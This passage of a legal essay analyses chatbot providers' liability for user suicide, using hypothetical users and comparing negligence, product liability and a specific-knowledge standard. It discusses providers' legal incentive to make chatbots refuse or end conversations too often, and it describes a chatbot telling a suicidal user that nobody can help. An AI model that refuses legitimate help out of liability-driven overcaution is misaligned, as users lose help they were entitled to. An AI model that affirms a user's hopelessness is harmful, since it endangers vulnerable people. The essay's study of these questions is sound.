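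Dev's case is almost the reverse, because nothing is obviously wrong with the chatbot. The provider failed by ignoring a letter that gave an ordinary complaint about sleep a more serious meaning. Product liability handles this poorly unless a court treats the lack of a process for handling such letters as part of the product's design. Negligence and the specific-knowledge standard can consider the letter directly.

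### Is general knowledge enough?

General knowledge of a danger can be enough to require a safer design. A carmaker does not need to know which driver will crash before it fits better brakes. Likewise, if a provider knows that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, it should try to repair them before it knows which users are at risk.

General knowledge is a much weaker reason to interfere with particular accounts. The provider cannot tell from it whose conversation to read or whose family to contact, so acting on it would mean monitoring almost everyone. Courts could resolve much of the dispute between product liability and the specific-knowledge standard by applying them to different precautions. The provider would need only general knowledge before changing how the chatbot responds to all users, but would need specific knowledge before intruding on one of them.

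The argument for imposing little duty of care is still relevant to precautions that change the chatbot for everyone, because they can make it less useful to adults who were never in danger.

### Should a provider that looks harder face more liability?

A company that studies its product's dangers creates documents that a plaintiff can use. They may help prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan therefore warns that liability can discourage companies from investigating those dangers. He considers this especially worrying for AI because so much of the expertise needed to understand it is inside the companies.

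Suppose a hidden weakness in a chatbot contributes to ten deaths a year. A $2 million test would reveal it, and a $30 million repair would prevent all ten deaths. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the company should spend the $32 million to avoid $100 million of harm. But without the test results, only two families can prove that the weakness caused their relative's death, so a company that skips the test pays $20 million and saves $12 million.

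Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the families must still prove causation. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a company has not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose harm. If legislatures tripled the damages in this example, not running the test would cost the company $60 million, so it would do better to run it.

Sharkey and Ramakrishnan disagree mainly about what liability does without outside oversight. Sharkey says that liability brings information to light, which seems to contradict Ramakrishnan's conclusion, but her main example is the drug industry, where a regulator requires testing before lawsuits begin. Ramakrishnan also wants regulators or independent experts to check how companies investigate their models.

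Under negligence, careful investigation can also help a provider. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI cites what it calls thorough safety testing. Such evidence is less useful under strict liability. A court applying the specific-knowledge standard could preserve the incentive to investigate by excusing a provider that responded sensibly to a flag, even if its response failed.

### Refusing, redirecting or staying in the conversation

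Courts are likely to hear more about harmful replies than harmful refusals. Ben's family can show a jury the sentence in which the chatbot agreed that nobody could help him, but if it had ended the conversation instead, they would struggle to prove that another hour of talking would have saved him. Providers therefore have reason to refuse too often, even under a standard that treats both mistakes equally.

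The malfunction rule could strengthen this tendency, since a chatbot that refuses to answer is unlikely to produce outrageous output. Courts could limit it by asking what the provider's tests showed about people who were refused, and by treating the abrupt ending of a conversation as a possible failure of care.

The right response also varies between users, so a statutory command to refer or refuse would fit some of them badly. The chatbot should answer Ana. It should keep talking with Ben, but withhold information about methods and ask about his immediate safety. Cara needs the same kind of replies as Ben, but after weeks of flags an employee should also review her account and consider alerting a parent. An employee should read the letter about Dev and look at his recent conversations before deciding whether to do more.

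### Do benefits to other users count?

Providers receive only a small part of the value their chatbots create. Suppose one million people ask a question like Ana's, and each answer is worth $20 to the person who asked and earns the provider 10 cents. One person uses the information to end their life, a loss valued at $10 million. The answers are worth $20 million in total, so providing them does more good than harm. But a provider liable for every misuse would pay $10 million to earn $100,000, and would stop answering.

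This is Ramakrishnan's main economic argument for negligence, which would let the provider defend the answers by pointing to their benefits. The argument is weaker against product liability in the form most courts apply to designs. Under California's risk-benefit test, jurors also weigh what users would lose, so they could reach the same result in Ana's case.

A family can object that it is unfair for them to bear all the harm from something that benefits a million strangers. An English judge made a similar argument in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), that the owner of a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that a machine that cannot earn enough to cover that damage should not operate. Ramakrishnan replies that markets do not always reward useful products enough for this to work, and that liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market. This is a reason for the provider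 to keep answering, but it does not compensate Ana's family. A public compensation fund could help them without discouraging useful answers, though someone would have to pay for it.

### Autonomy and privacy

Respect for adults' choices is a good reason not to call the police whenever someone mentions death, but a much weaker reason to excuse the chatbot for telling Ben, without any basis, that nobody can help. A provider can respect his right to make decisions and still be responsible for that reply.

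Dev's case is harder because he has not chosen to tell the provider about his suicide attempt. His mother may be right, or she may be trying to control an adult son who has cut off contact. The provider can check his account without telling her what it finds. If it then makes the chatbot ask about suicide, it probably has to tell Dev that someone raised a concern in order to be honest with him, which could make him stop using the service or damage his relationship with his family. A reasonable provider might accept that risk when the letter describes a recent attempt, but not when it says only that he seems unhappy.

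A lower duty toward adults could also reduce their privacy, because the provider would have to distinguish them from children. Its age estimates are sometimes wrong. Asking every user for an identity document would be more reliable, but many adults who want to be left alone would find that more intrusive than a safer reply.
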